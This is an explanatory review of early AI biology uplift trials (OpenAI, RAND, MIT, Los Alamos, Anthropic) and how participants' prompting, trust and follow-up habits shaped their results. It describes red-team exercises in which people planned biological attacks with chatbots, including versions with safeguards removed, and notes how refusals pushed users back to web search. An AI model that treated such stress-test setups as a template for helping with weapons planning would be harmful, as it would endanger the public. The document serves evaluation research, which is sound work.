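# How participants' use of chatbots shaped early results on AI assistance with biology

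## What an uplift trial measures and where the user's skill enters

An uplift trial compares people who do a task with an AI model to people who do it with only the internet. Uplift is how much better the group with the model does. Researchers run these trials in biology because they are concerned about weapons. Making a dangerous pathogen takes training that few people have, and a chatbot able to coach a beginner could enable many more people to do it. The trials use safer substitutes, such as written plans, exam-style questions or routine laboratory procedures with harmless materials. Many recruit novices, who have little or no practical biology training, though each trial sets its own limit on training.

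The obvious alternative is to test the model by itself on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. For some years models scored below human experts, and a company could cite the gap to argue that the danger was remote. According to an essay from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that argument stopped working in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But that score doesn't show whether a beginner could get the same knowledge out of the model and use it. Experts write the benchmark questions in expert vocabulary and supply the relevant facts, while beginners in a laboratory have to write their own questions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, said in *Latest from the FMF* that it helped pay for a large laboratory study to find out whether frontier systems can help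 non-experts carry out expert-level biological tasks.

### The two arms

Researchers randomly assign participants to one of two groups. The LLM arm can use large language models (LLMs, the technology behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots) and the internet, while the internet arm can use only the internet. Because both arms can search the internet, the comparison isolates what the model adds to ordinary searching. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use chatbots probably differ from those who don't, for example in age and schooling.

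In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such studies in biology and other fields. Of the 16 studies they discussed, 15 randomised participants and six concerned biology. The median study had 110 participants, which is not many for detecting a modest effect.

Keeping AI out of the internet arm now takes work. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that six in ten US adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. Unless a trial turns off those summaries and blocks chatbots, the internet arm becomes a weak LLM arm, and measured uplift shrinks for a reason unrelated to participants' skill. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues to expect more cheating than in a drug trial, where the control group can't easily get the drug.

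*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) objects that the word "uplift" presumes an improvement, whereas a trial can also find no effect or a harmful one. Negative uplift is a real possibility in biology, since a model can confidently mislead a beginner.

### One score for a model and its users

An uplift trial gives a single score for the model and its users together. METR describes the result as a combination of the model's maximum capability and the participants' ability to use it, so the same model may score differently with other participants. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that someone who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning. This is a practitioner's hunch rather than a measurement, but much of the argument about the early trials depends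 on it.

Another of their interviewees complained that readers confuse how well people can use AI for this task now with how well they would use it if a company released the model and they had a few years to improve. A trial measures the first, but whoever decides on a release usually needs to know the second, especially when anyone can download the model and the company cannot take it back.

### From question to action

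A novice whose experiment has failed might type a question to the model. Once the model answers, the novice judges the answer, follows it up or gives up, and then acts, for example by changing the procedure or writing something on the answer sheet. The model's ability directly affects only its answer, and every other step depends on the novice.

Elicitation means getting the best answer a model can give through the choice of wording, context, images and follow-up messages. User proficiency is a person's skill at elicitation and at judging the model's answers, as distinct from knowledge of biology. Reports on the trials describe four behaviours that suggest a lack of user proficiency.

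Poor prompting happens at the start of an exchange, when the participant asks a vague question, leaves out what has already gone wrong, or gives a few words of description instead of a photograph. The model then gives a weaker answer than it could have, which moves the LLM arm's score closer to the internet arm's.

Low trust can lower a participant's score even after the model has given a correct answer, because the participant may doubt it and use something else. This is called under-reliance. Over-reliance, which means accepting the model's wrong answers, also lowers scores. Distrust therefore lowers scores only where the model is right more often than whatever the participant does instead. With a weak model, sceptical participants may score higher than trusting ones.

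Some participants abandon a promising approach that the model has led them to, and try a different one or turn to a search engine. This hurts their performance especially in tasks with many steps. If a trial counts only finished work, a participant who drops a sound plan halfway scores the same as one who never had a plan, so the result doesn't reflect the model's help.

Participants who follow up little accept the first reply without asking what a term means, what to do if a step fails, or how certain the answer is. The trial then measures the value of a first reply, though much of a chatbot's value may come from later ones. Participants can also follow up by consulting a second model, but only if they think of it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting benchmark tests and does not cover uplift trials, but it comes with a separate list of issues that arise in them. According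 to that list, access to several models may raise scores because participants can have one check another's work.

Small failings add up along the chain. If a participant preserves 80 percent of the model's potential help at each of four points, and the losses are independent, 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 leaves about 41 percent. No single step need look bad in the transcript. (Clumsy searching in the internet arm works in the opposite direction. It lowers the score that researchers subtract, and so inflates uplift.)

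### Not knowing chatbots, not knowing biology

A participant's chat transcript can be short for different reasons. A retired biologist who has never used a chatbot might type keywords into it as if it were a search engine and get thin replies, but would see what was missing from them. A student who uses chatbots every day but knows no biology might write fluent prompts, receive a procedure with a step missing, and ask nothing further because nothing looks wrong. A few weeks' practice with chatbots would probably help the biologist a good deal, but it would do little for the student, who doesn't know what to ask.

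In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) offer both explanations for the results of their eight-week trial. Novices may know too little to recognise a wrong answer or decide what to ask next, and they may also have had trouble getting the models to perform as well as they could. Laboratory work makes the first problem worse because much of it depends on tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words, such as how to handle cells or judge their health by eye. A novice who can't tell that a culture looks unhealthy has no reason to ask about it.

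Paskov and colleagues list several ways to separate the two: measuring AI skill at recruitment and selecting on it, balancing the arms for prior experience, training everyone beforehand, or adjusting for skill in the analysis. *STREAM (ChemBio)* reports that most interviewees wanted participants to be trained in the tools or already know them when a trial is meant to measure the most a model could do. If participants are trained in chatbots but not in biology, and the behaviour persists among those who have clearly learned to prompt, ignorance of biology becomes the more likely cause. But a few hours' instruction may not be enough to teach anyone to prompt, so a null result from a short course is weak evidence.

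None of this is visible in the scores alone. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), the write-up of a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that uplift studies should stop pursuing statistical power and aim for a rich description of how participants work with the tools. That seems too strong, since measuring the size of the uplift requires a large enough comparison. But researchers also need a record of what participants typed and did to explain why a trial's uplift was small.

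### The realised share

A standalone model score is what a model scores on a task with no human participant involved. One might expect a person with a model to do at least as well as the model alone. Often they don't: Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that standalone models frequently beat the novices who were consulting them. The realised share puts a number on the shortfall. It is the part of the gap between the internet arm and the standalone model that assisted people close:

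realised share = (assisted score − internet score) / (standalone score − internet score)

In an invented example, the internet arm gets 10 percent of the questions right, the LLM arm 25 percent, and the model alone 50 percent. Uplift is 15 percentage points, and people could have gained 40 points by matching the model alone, so the realised share is 15/40, or 0.375. A share of 0 means the model added nothing to searching, and a share of 1 means people using it did exactly as well as the model alone.

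The ratio doesn't show whether novices lose right answers by prompting badly or by rejecting what the model gives them. Suppose the model alone gets 50 of 100 questions right. Novices might word their prompts so badly that they get only 25 right answers from it, and accept them all. Or they might get all 50 and reject half. Either way, they hand in 25 right answers and the ratio is 0.375, but a lesson in prompting would help only the novices who prompted badly.

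The realised share can fall even when people are getting more help. If a new model scores 90 percent alone and the LLM arm rises to 34 percent, uplift grows from 15 points to 24 while the realised share drops from 0.375 to 0.30. The share is also unstable when the model scores barely higher than the internet arm. If the internet arm scores 10 percent and the model scores 12 percent, a one-point change in the LLM arm's score moves the share by 0.5.

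The standalone score depends on how well the researchers prompted the model, and a person who brings something of their own can beat it, which gives a share above 1. Averages also hide differences between users. A share of 0.375 might come from a group of middling users or from a few excellent ones among many who made no progress. For misuse the excellent few matter most, and Paskov and colleagues warn that policy decisions often depend on rare or adversarial behaviour, not on average effects.

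The ratio is meaningless for work done by hand, because a chatbot can't hold a pipette and so has no standalone score for growing cells. Its score on written questions about growing cells measures a different task. Using that score as the denominator would mean blaming participants' use of the chatbot for a gap that may come from their manual skill or from the model's inability to see the bench.

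### How many people had used a chatbot

Familiarity with chatbots changed quickly during the years these trials ran. The best long-running series of polls comes from the Pew Research Center, which has asked Americans about ChatGPT since 2023. The months of the two earliest polls shown here come from HR Dive, a trade news site.

| Poll | US adults who have used ChatGPT | Aged 18–29 |
|---|---|---|
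| July 2023 | 18% | 33% |
| February 2024 | 23% | 43% |
| 2025 | 34% | 58% |
| February 2026 | 44% | 61% |

The last step needs some caution because Pew changed its question. It had previously asked people who had heard of ChatGPT whether they had ever used it, but in 2026 it also asked about other chatbots. In February 2026, 49 percent of adults used a chatbot of any brand.

Fewer than a quarter of American adults had tried ChatGPT when OpenAI published its GPT-4 study in January 2024. About a third had tried it by the eight-week trial in the summer of 2025. Trials often recruit students, who are better represented by the right-hand column, and more than half of that age group had tried ChatGPT by 2025.

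Having used a chatbot does not mean being skilled with one, however. In the Pew Research Center's 2026 survey, only 24 percent of adults used one daily, and 18 percent were extremely or very confident in their ability to use one. Even among adults under 30, Gottfried and colleagues found that only about three in ten were that confident. The share of under-30s who use ChatGPT also barely changed between 2025 and 2026. If young participants have become better at using chatbots since the 2025 trials, most of the gain must have come from practice among existing users, which Pew's question about use cannot detect.

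## The first text-based trials, 2023 and 2024

The earliest studies gave chatbot users written tasks instead of laboratory work. The first was a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2023. Two larger studies followed in January 2024, one from the think tank RAND and one from OpenAI. Hong and colleagues class all three as tests of planning and information retrieval, since participants only had to find information and write it down. The models date from 2023, so the scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform. The findings on how participants used the models may be less outdated, but the researchers recorded this mostly in passing.

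### How much GPT-4 helped

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology, for *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). In each group, 25 participants chosen at random had GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the other 25 had only the internet.

Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Each task concerned a different agent and process, so that nobody could combine the answers into a working plan. Participants worked alone in supervised sessions of up to five hours and spent 20 to 30 minutes per task on average. Graders scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it included the key steps) and for completeness (whether it included the details needed to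 carry them out). They did not know which arm an answer came from.

Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI suggests that some of the gain in completeness may only reflect how much people wrote down, because models produce long answers and people searching the web don't record every detail they find. Participants with GPT-4 were no faster than those without it and did not find the tasks any easier.

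None of these gains was statistically significant by OpenAI's test. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, which means that a difference at least that large would occur less than 5 percent of the time if the model had no effect. Because OpenAI ran many comparisons, any of which could look significant by luck, it applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, the threshold would be 0.005. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, objected that the correction was unnecessary because the study had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that a single test of total accuracy would have given a significant result.

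Marcus also pointed out that experts with GPT-4 outscored those without it on all five tasks, and compared this to five coin flips landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. That comparison overstates the evidence because the same 50 experts did every task. If the GPT-4 group happened to include stronger people, it would tend to lead on all five. Still, GPT-4 probably helped the experts somewhat, and the average may hide its effect on the top scores, which matter most for misuse. Marcus noted that on one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached 8 out of 10, compared with one of the 25 without it.

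The scoring rule may also have hidden some of the model's help. An answer that missed a basic step earned no points for the more advanced steps that depended on it. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, observed that someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right would score about the same as someone who got nothing right. A participant could therefore prompt well, receive a good answer from GPT-4, leave out one line when copying it, and score as if the model had not helped.

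### Training, familiarity and use

OpenAI wanted to measure the most that GPT-4 could help a person, so it tried to prevent poor prompting. Gryphon's staff used material from OpenAI to train every participant to use language models. They advised participants to ask the model to work step by step, give evidence for its conclusions, and say when it was unsure. They also warned that models make things up. Participants then had time to try the models and ask questions of staff from Gryphon or OpenAI. This was more help than most new ChatGPT users got. But OpenAI doesn't report how long the training lasted or whether participants followed the advice during the tasks.

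A background survey asked participants how often they already used language models. About half of the students used one every day, and very few of the experts did. OpenAI had worried that practice would affect the scores. It found no relationship between earlier use and accuracy, but had too few people in each category to rule one out. Several interviewees for *STREAM (ChemBio)* later recommended collecting information on participants' earlier use.

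Comparing the two cohorts also seems to suggest that unfamiliarity with chatbots was not the main obstacle. The experts had less practice with chatbots than the students but gained three and a half times as much accuracy. However, OpenAI had given the experts a version of GPT-4 that was easier to use, which it describes as a way of making up for their inexperience. The experts also knew far more biology. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better.

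The query logs weakly support this idea. OpenAI's staff read ten responses from each cohort and found that the experts asked more detailed questions. But the staff read only about one in twelve of the LLM arm's roughly 250 answers, and they did not rate the questions on any scale.

The logs also show how much people used GPT-4, which was optional even in the LLM arm. Participants with access opened fewer web pages per question, so the model replaced some of their searching. Students seemed to send it more messages than experts. A small but noticeable share of the LLM arm either never used GPT-4 or used nothing else. Non-users dilute the measured effect. If a model raises its users' scores by one point and a fifth of the group ignores it, the group's average rises by only 0.8 points. OpenAI kept the non-users in its analysis, reasoning that a real attacker might also overlook a useful tool.

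### Refusals that pass for weak prompting

OpenAI gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. For security reasons, it gave the students the standard version, which sometimes refused. OpenAI noticed that the students spent a good deal of time dealing with these refusals.

A model's refusal can look like poor prompting by the participant. Suppose a student asks a clear question and the model refuses to answer. The student then asks something more general, gets a general reply, and writes a vague answer. Someone who looks only at the last exchange, or at the score, would conclude that the student didn't know how to ask. If the student switches to a search engine instead, the short conversation makes it look as if they gave up on a useful tool and didn't think to follow up. In either case, teaching the student to prompt better would help little, because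 the company has deliberately limited what the model will answer.

OpenAI counted the refusals in two ways. A simple text search found them in about 10 percent of student conversations and 1 percent of expert conversations. A classifier built on GPT-4 found refusals or technical errors in 28 student responses and 17 expert responses. The gap between students and experts is much narrower in the classifier's count, perhaps because most of the expert responses it flagged were technical errors.

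A rough calculation suggests that refusals do not account for all of the students' smaller gain. The 25 students with GPT-4 gave about 125 answers, which would have needed about 79 more points in total to gain an average of 0.88 points instead of 0.25. If the whole shortfall came from the 28 responses in which the classifier found a problem, each of them must have lost nearly three points out of ten. A loss that large is possible, particularly if an early refusal discouraged students from asking direct questions later, but the experts' knowledge of biology probably explains part of the difference. With groups of 25, chance could explain part of it too.

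The two versions differed in more than their refusals. The research model gave longer lists (18 items versus 10 in one example) and included web addresses for its sources, some of them made up. An expert who copied a longer list might score higher for completeness without being better at prompting.

OpenAI also switched off GPT-4's browsing and data analysis tools for everyone. Participants who wanted to check a recent paper had to leave the chat and use a search engine, so web searches in the logs are weak evidence that they distrusted the model. OpenAI acknowledged that tools could have made the model considerably more useful. Its later ChatGPT Agent can browse the web and do multi-step research. *Risky Business*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that OpenAI classified that system as having high capability in biology, meaning that OpenAI saw a risk that it could meaningfully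 help novices. OpenAI had not reached that conclusion about GPT-4.

OpenAI dealt with the refusal problem in its next study, described in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). It randomly assigned experts and novices to work with the internet, standard GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o that did not refuse. Participants in the two GPT-4o conditions came from the same cohort and had similar training, so comparing their results gives an estimate of how much refusals reduced performance. OpenAI published the pass rates in a chart but did not report what participants typed.

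According to a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the chart shows that novices passed 20 to 30 percent of the time with the internet and 50 to 70 percent with GPT-4o. Experts with only the internet passed 30 to 50 percent of the time. So within months of the GPT-4 study, OpenAI had a result showing a large gain for novices. A later OpenAI document put GPT-4o's score without human help at around zero on what seems to be the same test. If the figures are comparable, the model helped novices far more than its own score would suggest. The realised share is not a useful measure here. With scores of 25 percent for the internet, 60 percent with assistance and 0 for the model alone, it is 35/−25, or −1.4, even though uplift is large.

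The post warns that OpenAI may have changed the questions or the scoring between the two documents. Still, a long written question may well suit a person and a model working together, since the person can split it into parts and ask again about whatever is missing. OpenAI gave this as a reason for testing people. But Zhang and colleagues later found that models alone often outperformed the novices who used them, so how much a person adds seems to depend on the task and the model.

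### Teams with weeks to plan

OpenAI gave its participants up to five hours for all five tasks. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) was a seven-week red-team study, in which researchers play the part of attackers. Twelve teams of three each wrote a plan for one of four invented scenarios. In every scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had a chatbot labelled LLM A, and one had a different chatbot, labelled LLM B. Each member could spend up to 80 hours.

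These teams had relevant experience. The authors recommended that each one include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of LLMs. To prepare for using the chatbot, the teams received a two-page introduction to conversing with it, managing context and writing prompts. They received much less preparation than OpenAI's participants but had more chance to learn by doing, because they used the chatbot over seven weeks.

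Eight specialists rated each plan's biological and operational feasibility on a scale from 1 to 9. The viability score was the geometric mean of the two ratings, the square root of their product, which gives a plan that is strong in only one respect a lower score than an ordinary average would. One team with LLM A scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, so its viability score was √(1.25 × 4.50) = 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88.

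| Teams | Average viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 3.52 | – | – |
| With LLM A | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| With LLM B | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Both chatbots together | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The study was too small to detect a modest effect. According to Mouton and colleagues, it could detect a difference of about one point, but detecting a difference of 0.22 would have taken ten times as many teams. The baseline came from four internet-only teams, one of which spent the first page of its plan disputing its scenario. Mouton and colleagues still concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the capabilities of the models of summer 2023. They based this partly on the chat logs, where they found no output that gave a team a meaningful advantage, and partly on the plans, none of which the judges considered satisfactory.

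RAND's later paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* argues for a different conclusion about newer models. It describes conversations with three models from 2024 and concludes that they could give accurate guidance. The researchers did the prompting themselves and had no internet-only arm, so their work is evidence about what a model can supply to a capable questioner but doesn't measure uplift.

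Three extra teams in the 2024 study came closer to testing user proficiency. Two of them, the "crimson" teams, had operational experience but knew little about biology or LLMs. They scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest of all 15 teams. Because they lacked both kinds of knowledge, their scores can't show which gap hurt them more. No crimson team was limited to the internet, so it is also unknown whether the chatbots helped them a little or held them back.

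Members of the "black" team were highly experienced with LLMs but had no background in biology or operations. The team scored 5.24, the highest of all and almost double the average for the regular teams that had a chatbot in the same scenario. After reviewing the logs and talking to the team, Mouton and colleagues attributed the score to careful reading of published research, with little contribution from the chatbot, so the result isn't strong evidence that skill with chatbots improves results.

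The black team also started late, and the judges scored it without their formal discussion, which had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put the black team at about 4.7, below a regular team that scored 5.11 in another scenario but still well above the other teams in its own. Walsh concluded that who is on a team probably matters more than whether it has a chatbot. The spread of scores fits that conclusion, but there was only one black team, and its members may have stood out because they were good at research.

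### An hour in a classroom

The MIT exercise is the earliest of the three studies and has the weakest design. In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023), three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots for help in planning a pandemic. The groups came from a course on biological risk, so they had already heard experts discuss the subject. Each group shared one computer for the chatbots, which included GPT-4 with a limit of 25 questions. Members could also use search engines on their own devices.

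Soice and colleagues concluded that once scientists had identified pandemic agents, chatbots would put them within reach of people with little or no laboratory training, but the exercise could not establish this. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) points out that it lacked a critical baseline, a comparison with what people could find on the internet. Because the students could also search the web during the hour, it is uncertain how much the chatbots contributed. Soice and colleagues describe the exercise as qualitative, without detailed records, and based their account on what each group reported at the end.

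### The evidence for the four behaviours

The original accounts of these studies remain the main evidence of what users did, because commentary has added little about their behaviour. Marcus wrote about statistics, Walsh about scoring and the make-up of teams, and Peppin and colleagues about sample sizes and baselines.

| Behaviour | OpenAI | Mouton and colleagues | Soice and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
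| Poor prompting | Inferred from a small sample of questions | Inferred from the crimson teams' low scores | Silent |
| Distrust of correct answers | Inferred at most, from people who never used the model | Document doubt and checking, but not whether the answers were correct | Silent |
| Dropping a promising approach | Silent | Document a return to web search, mainly because of refusals | Silent |
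| Few follow-up questions | Reports message counts only | Silent on how common it was | Silent, and a question limit restricted follow-up |

None of the researchers graded prompts. Students asked less detailed questions than PhD biologists, as one would expect from their training, but that doesn't show that they wrote bad prompts given what they knew. Mouton and colleagues say only that inexperience with biology and LLMs may have held the crimson teams back. At MIT, each group reported how much prompting effort it needed to get answers, but Soice and colleagues had no systematic record of prompts from which to judge their quality.

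Distrust is better documented, because RAND interviewed its teams afterward. One team with LLM A got a fair amount of information from it but still used Google to confirm it. A team with LLM B found that it needed to do more fact-checking the longer it used the model. Another thought the chatbot's help might be "a net neutral" after counting the time spent on verification. Mouton and colleagues do not report how often the doubted answers were right, so this distrust can't be classed as under-reliance, and checking was sensible with an unreliable model from 2023.

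There are also signs of the opposite problem, over-reliance. One LLM B team was pleased with the model and felt that it had obtained the information it needed, yet its plan received the lowest score of the 12 regular teams. According to the paper, LLM B may have supplied errors that teams failed to check, or checking may have slowed the teams down. Either could explain LLM B's lower average, but the data are insufficient to tell.

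Mouton and colleagues give no example of a RAND team that received a sound idea from a chatbot and then dropped it. Several teams did turn away from their chatbot, however. One team with LLM A found it hard to use even as a research assistant and "defaulted to using Google instead". The logs show that LLM A refused many detailed questions, especially on biology, which sent its users back to the web. Some teams also tried to work with the model continuously, but most went back to giving it separate pieces of the work. Mouton and colleagues think the complexity of the planning task was the likely reason.

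Follow-up questions are the hardest to assess. One team with LLM B said that it sometimes took four or five attempts to get an answer, so at least some users persisted. At MIT, the limit of 25 GPT-4 questions and the one-hour session restricted follow-up regardless of the students' habits. OpenAI published message counts but did not separate follow-up questions from new ones. Its refusal figures imply that students in its study held roughly 300 conversations for their 125 answers, so many of them must have returned to GPT-4 more than once for the same task. They had time to return more often, since the median participant finished in a little over three of the five hours available and only two of the 100 ran out of time. But people with GPT-4 took about as long as people without it, so stopping early seems to have been common to both groups.

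## Small trials of 2025 at Los Alamos, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

Written tasks could not show whether a chatbot helps a beginner at a laboratory bench. In July 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced a study of that question with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in New Mexico. Experts and novices were to carry out standard procedures while talking to GPT-4o and showing it their equipment through a camera. Los Alamos later reported a more limited pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. All ten participants were novices, and those with a model typed their questions to ChatGPT o1, an early reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers.

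### Ten novices at the bench

The participants were Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Over three days they had to give harmless bacteria a new gene, grow the bacteria so that they made proinsulin (the molecule from which the body makes insulin), and prepare a sample for testing. Five people had o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. The researchers encouraged the o1 group to use "deep research", a mode in which the model searches the web and writes a long report. Anyone who failed could try once more.

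| Result | Internet arm (5 people) | LLM arm (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 | 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 | 4 |
| Final test detected proinsulin | 2 | 3 |

The LLM arm did better on every measure, but never by more than two people. If the model had made no difference, and the same four people would have finished on the first attempt with or without it, dividing the ten participants at random would still have put at least three of those four in the LLM arm about 26 percent of the time. With five people in each arm, a difference of at least four would be needed for statistical significance. Los Alamos National Laboratory's short notice *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) nevertheless presents the findings as showing ways that AI can raise novices' skills. The researchers say only that their results are consistent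 with uplift.

The researchers also had a specialist help participants who got stuck, which could include helping them write another prompt, and gave people who failed brief guidance before their second attempt. The pilot is therefore a poor test of user proficiency, because novices who would have given up or asked a vague question could turn to an expert. The internet arm got help too, which probably raised its completion rate and left less room for the model to improve on it. The researchers don't report how often they helped or whom.

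They concluded that the task was too easy to reveal uplift well, although their own help may have made it look easier than it was. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had run into a similar problem in a laboratory pilot with eight people in 2024. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that the pilot showed no sign of uplift and that everyone, including people with only the internet, did surprisingly well on its fairly basic procedures. When nearly everyone succeeds, a trial can't distinguish good chatbot users from poor ones.

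### Red buttons and long answers

The most detailed observations in the Los Alamos paper come from volunteers who tried the task while the researchers were still designing the study. The volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and speech. They generally found the interface distracting and ended up relying on text, although the researchers had thought that untrained people might respond better to spoken and visual instructions. Some complained that the model interrupted them with questions too often, some disliked its voice, and some had trouble getting a good camera view of their workspace.

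The model's instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had none, which caused a lot of confusion. Someone who knew the machine would have ignored the instruction, but a novice can't easily tell whether the model is wrong or the button is somewhere else. Better prompting might not have helped.

*Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia researcher, argues that these frictions matter more than the completion counts, because a confident mistake at the bench can waste hours and lead to unsafe improvisation. The counts are too small to show much, but the Los Alamos researchers didn't publish how often the error occurred or how much time it wasted, so its effect on success is also unknown.

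Switching to o1 with deep research seemed to solve the red-button problem, but participants then complained that the answers were too detailed and that reading them slowed the experiment down. An experienced user might have asked for a shorter answer. The researchers don't say whether anyone tried, but if nobody did, a minute of instruction on asking follow-up questions could have fixed this.

The abstract mentions observations of how participants interacted with one another, but the paper reports none. The researchers kept participants apart to stop them copying each other and to imitate an attacker working alone. They acknowledge that a model might help a group differently. For example, one member might notice an error another missed, or know how to get a better answer.

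For future studies, they recommend dividing a task into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, and recording the mistakes in each. Their own results show why this would help. Five of the nine people who reached the second day on their first attempt failed there, and nobody can tell why because there is no published record of what those five asked or did. The researchers also advise observers to record actions, such as the prompts people use, rather than guess what people are thinking. Their paper gives each person's passes and failures but no prompts or message counts, so it documents irritation with the interface much better than any of the four behaviours.

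Their advice on sample size is less convincing. They suggest making the LLM arm about as large as the inverse of the probability that an attacker would give up on the model after a failure. If that probability is 1 percent, the arm needs at least 100 people. Their reason is that they want to detect uplift that occurs about 1 percent of the time, but the probability that an attacker gives up is different from the probability that one succeeds. And even if 1 percent of users succeed, a group of 100 will contain no successes about 37 percent of the time.

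### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic's 2025 trials tested written work again and found much larger gains. The system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reports the model's safety tests, describes a trial in which participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other group also had a version of Claude without safeguards, which was much less likely to refuse requests. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. One set of participants worked for Anthropic, and another came from Sepal AI, an outside contractor.

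Anthropic ran a similar trial for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, with groups of eight to ten people from the contractors Sepal AI and Mercor. Participants had up to two days.

| Participants and model | Internet arm | LLM arm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24% ± 9 | 50% ± 21 | 2.1 |
| Anthropic staff, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27% ± 9 | 57% ± 20 | 2.1 |
| Outside participants, Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% ± 13 | 42% ± 11 | 1.7 |
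| Outside participants, Claude Opus 4 | 25% ± 13 | 63% ± 13 | 2.5 |

Every plan still contained at least one critical failure, a mistake serious enough to make the plan fail. Anthropic had decided in advance that the risk would be acceptable at a ratio of up to 2.8. Opus 4's ratio came close enough to that limit that the company released the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution.

The system cards contain little information about the participants' skill. Anthropic elsewhere describes people in one of these studies as novices, but it doesn't report how much they had used chatbots or what they typed. Anthropic gave them no guidance on using the tools. The best available evidence on the effect of practice is a comparison between Anthropic's staff and the people from Sepal AI. The staff had presumably practised more with Claude, yet they gained 30 points while the Sepal AI group gained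 26, and both groups roughly doubled the score of their internet arm. Extra practice therefore seems to have made little difference. However, contractors who supply people to AI companies may well send experienced chatbot users, in which case neither group was typical of beginners.

Scores varied more than twice as much among people with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as among people without it. The average had also doubled, so the variation was about the same in proportion to the average, as one would expect if Claude had simply doubled everybody's score. The wider spread therefore doesn't show that some participants knew how to use the model and others didn't. With Opus 4, the average rose to 63 percent, while scores varied no more than in the internet arm. Results with a stronger model may depend less on the user's skill, although groups of eight to ten give only a rough idea of how much people vary.

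One Anthropic employee scored 91 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If every employee could have done as well, the average user gained only 30 of a possible 64 percentage points. But this person may have known more biology than the others or been better at planning. Anthropic gives no score for a plan that Claude wrote alone, so readers can't calculate what share of Claude's potential help the users obtained.

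### One or two people in a group of ten

Results like these can depend heavily on a few individuals. In a hypothetical trial with ten people in each arm, everyone in the internet arm scores 25 percent. In the LLM arm, an ordinary user scores 40 percent, a user skilled at using the model scores 90 percent, and a reluctant user who ignores it scores 25 percent.

| Who is in the LLM arm | Average score | Uplift |
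|---|---|---|
| Ten ordinary users | 40% | 15 points |
| Nine ordinary users and one skilled user | 45% | 20 points |
| Eight ordinary users and two skilled users | 50% | 25 points |
| Eight ordinary users and two reluctant users | 37% | 12 points |

Every row uses the same model, but uplift ranges from 12 to 25 points. In an LLM arm of 100 people, two skilled users would raise uplift only from 15 points to 16.

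Random assignment doesn't prevent this in a small trial. Suppose two of the 20 recruits are skilled with chatbots, and that this skill is useless for ordinary web searching. Both will end up in the LLM arm about 24 percent of the time, giving an uplift of 25 points, and both will end up in the internet arm equally often, giving an uplift of 15 points. A second trial with the same recruits and the same model could therefore produce a very different result.

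Pass-or-fail results are even more fragile. At Los Alamos, each person accounted for 20 percentage points of an arm's success rate. If one fewer person in the LLM arm and one more in the internet arm had succeeded on the first attempt, the arms would have tied at two each.

The Anthropic results are sturdier. Anthropic doesn't give the size of the group that included the 91 percent scorer, but if it had ten members, leaving that person out would lower the average from 57 to about 53 percent, still nearly double the internet arm's 27 percent. One high scorer therefore doesn't explain the result, though it might be explained by the group being more able overall.

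### Why the gains were larger than in 2024

Anthropic attributes the contrast with RAND's 2024 null result to better models, but the trials also differed in other ways, some of which probably contributed.

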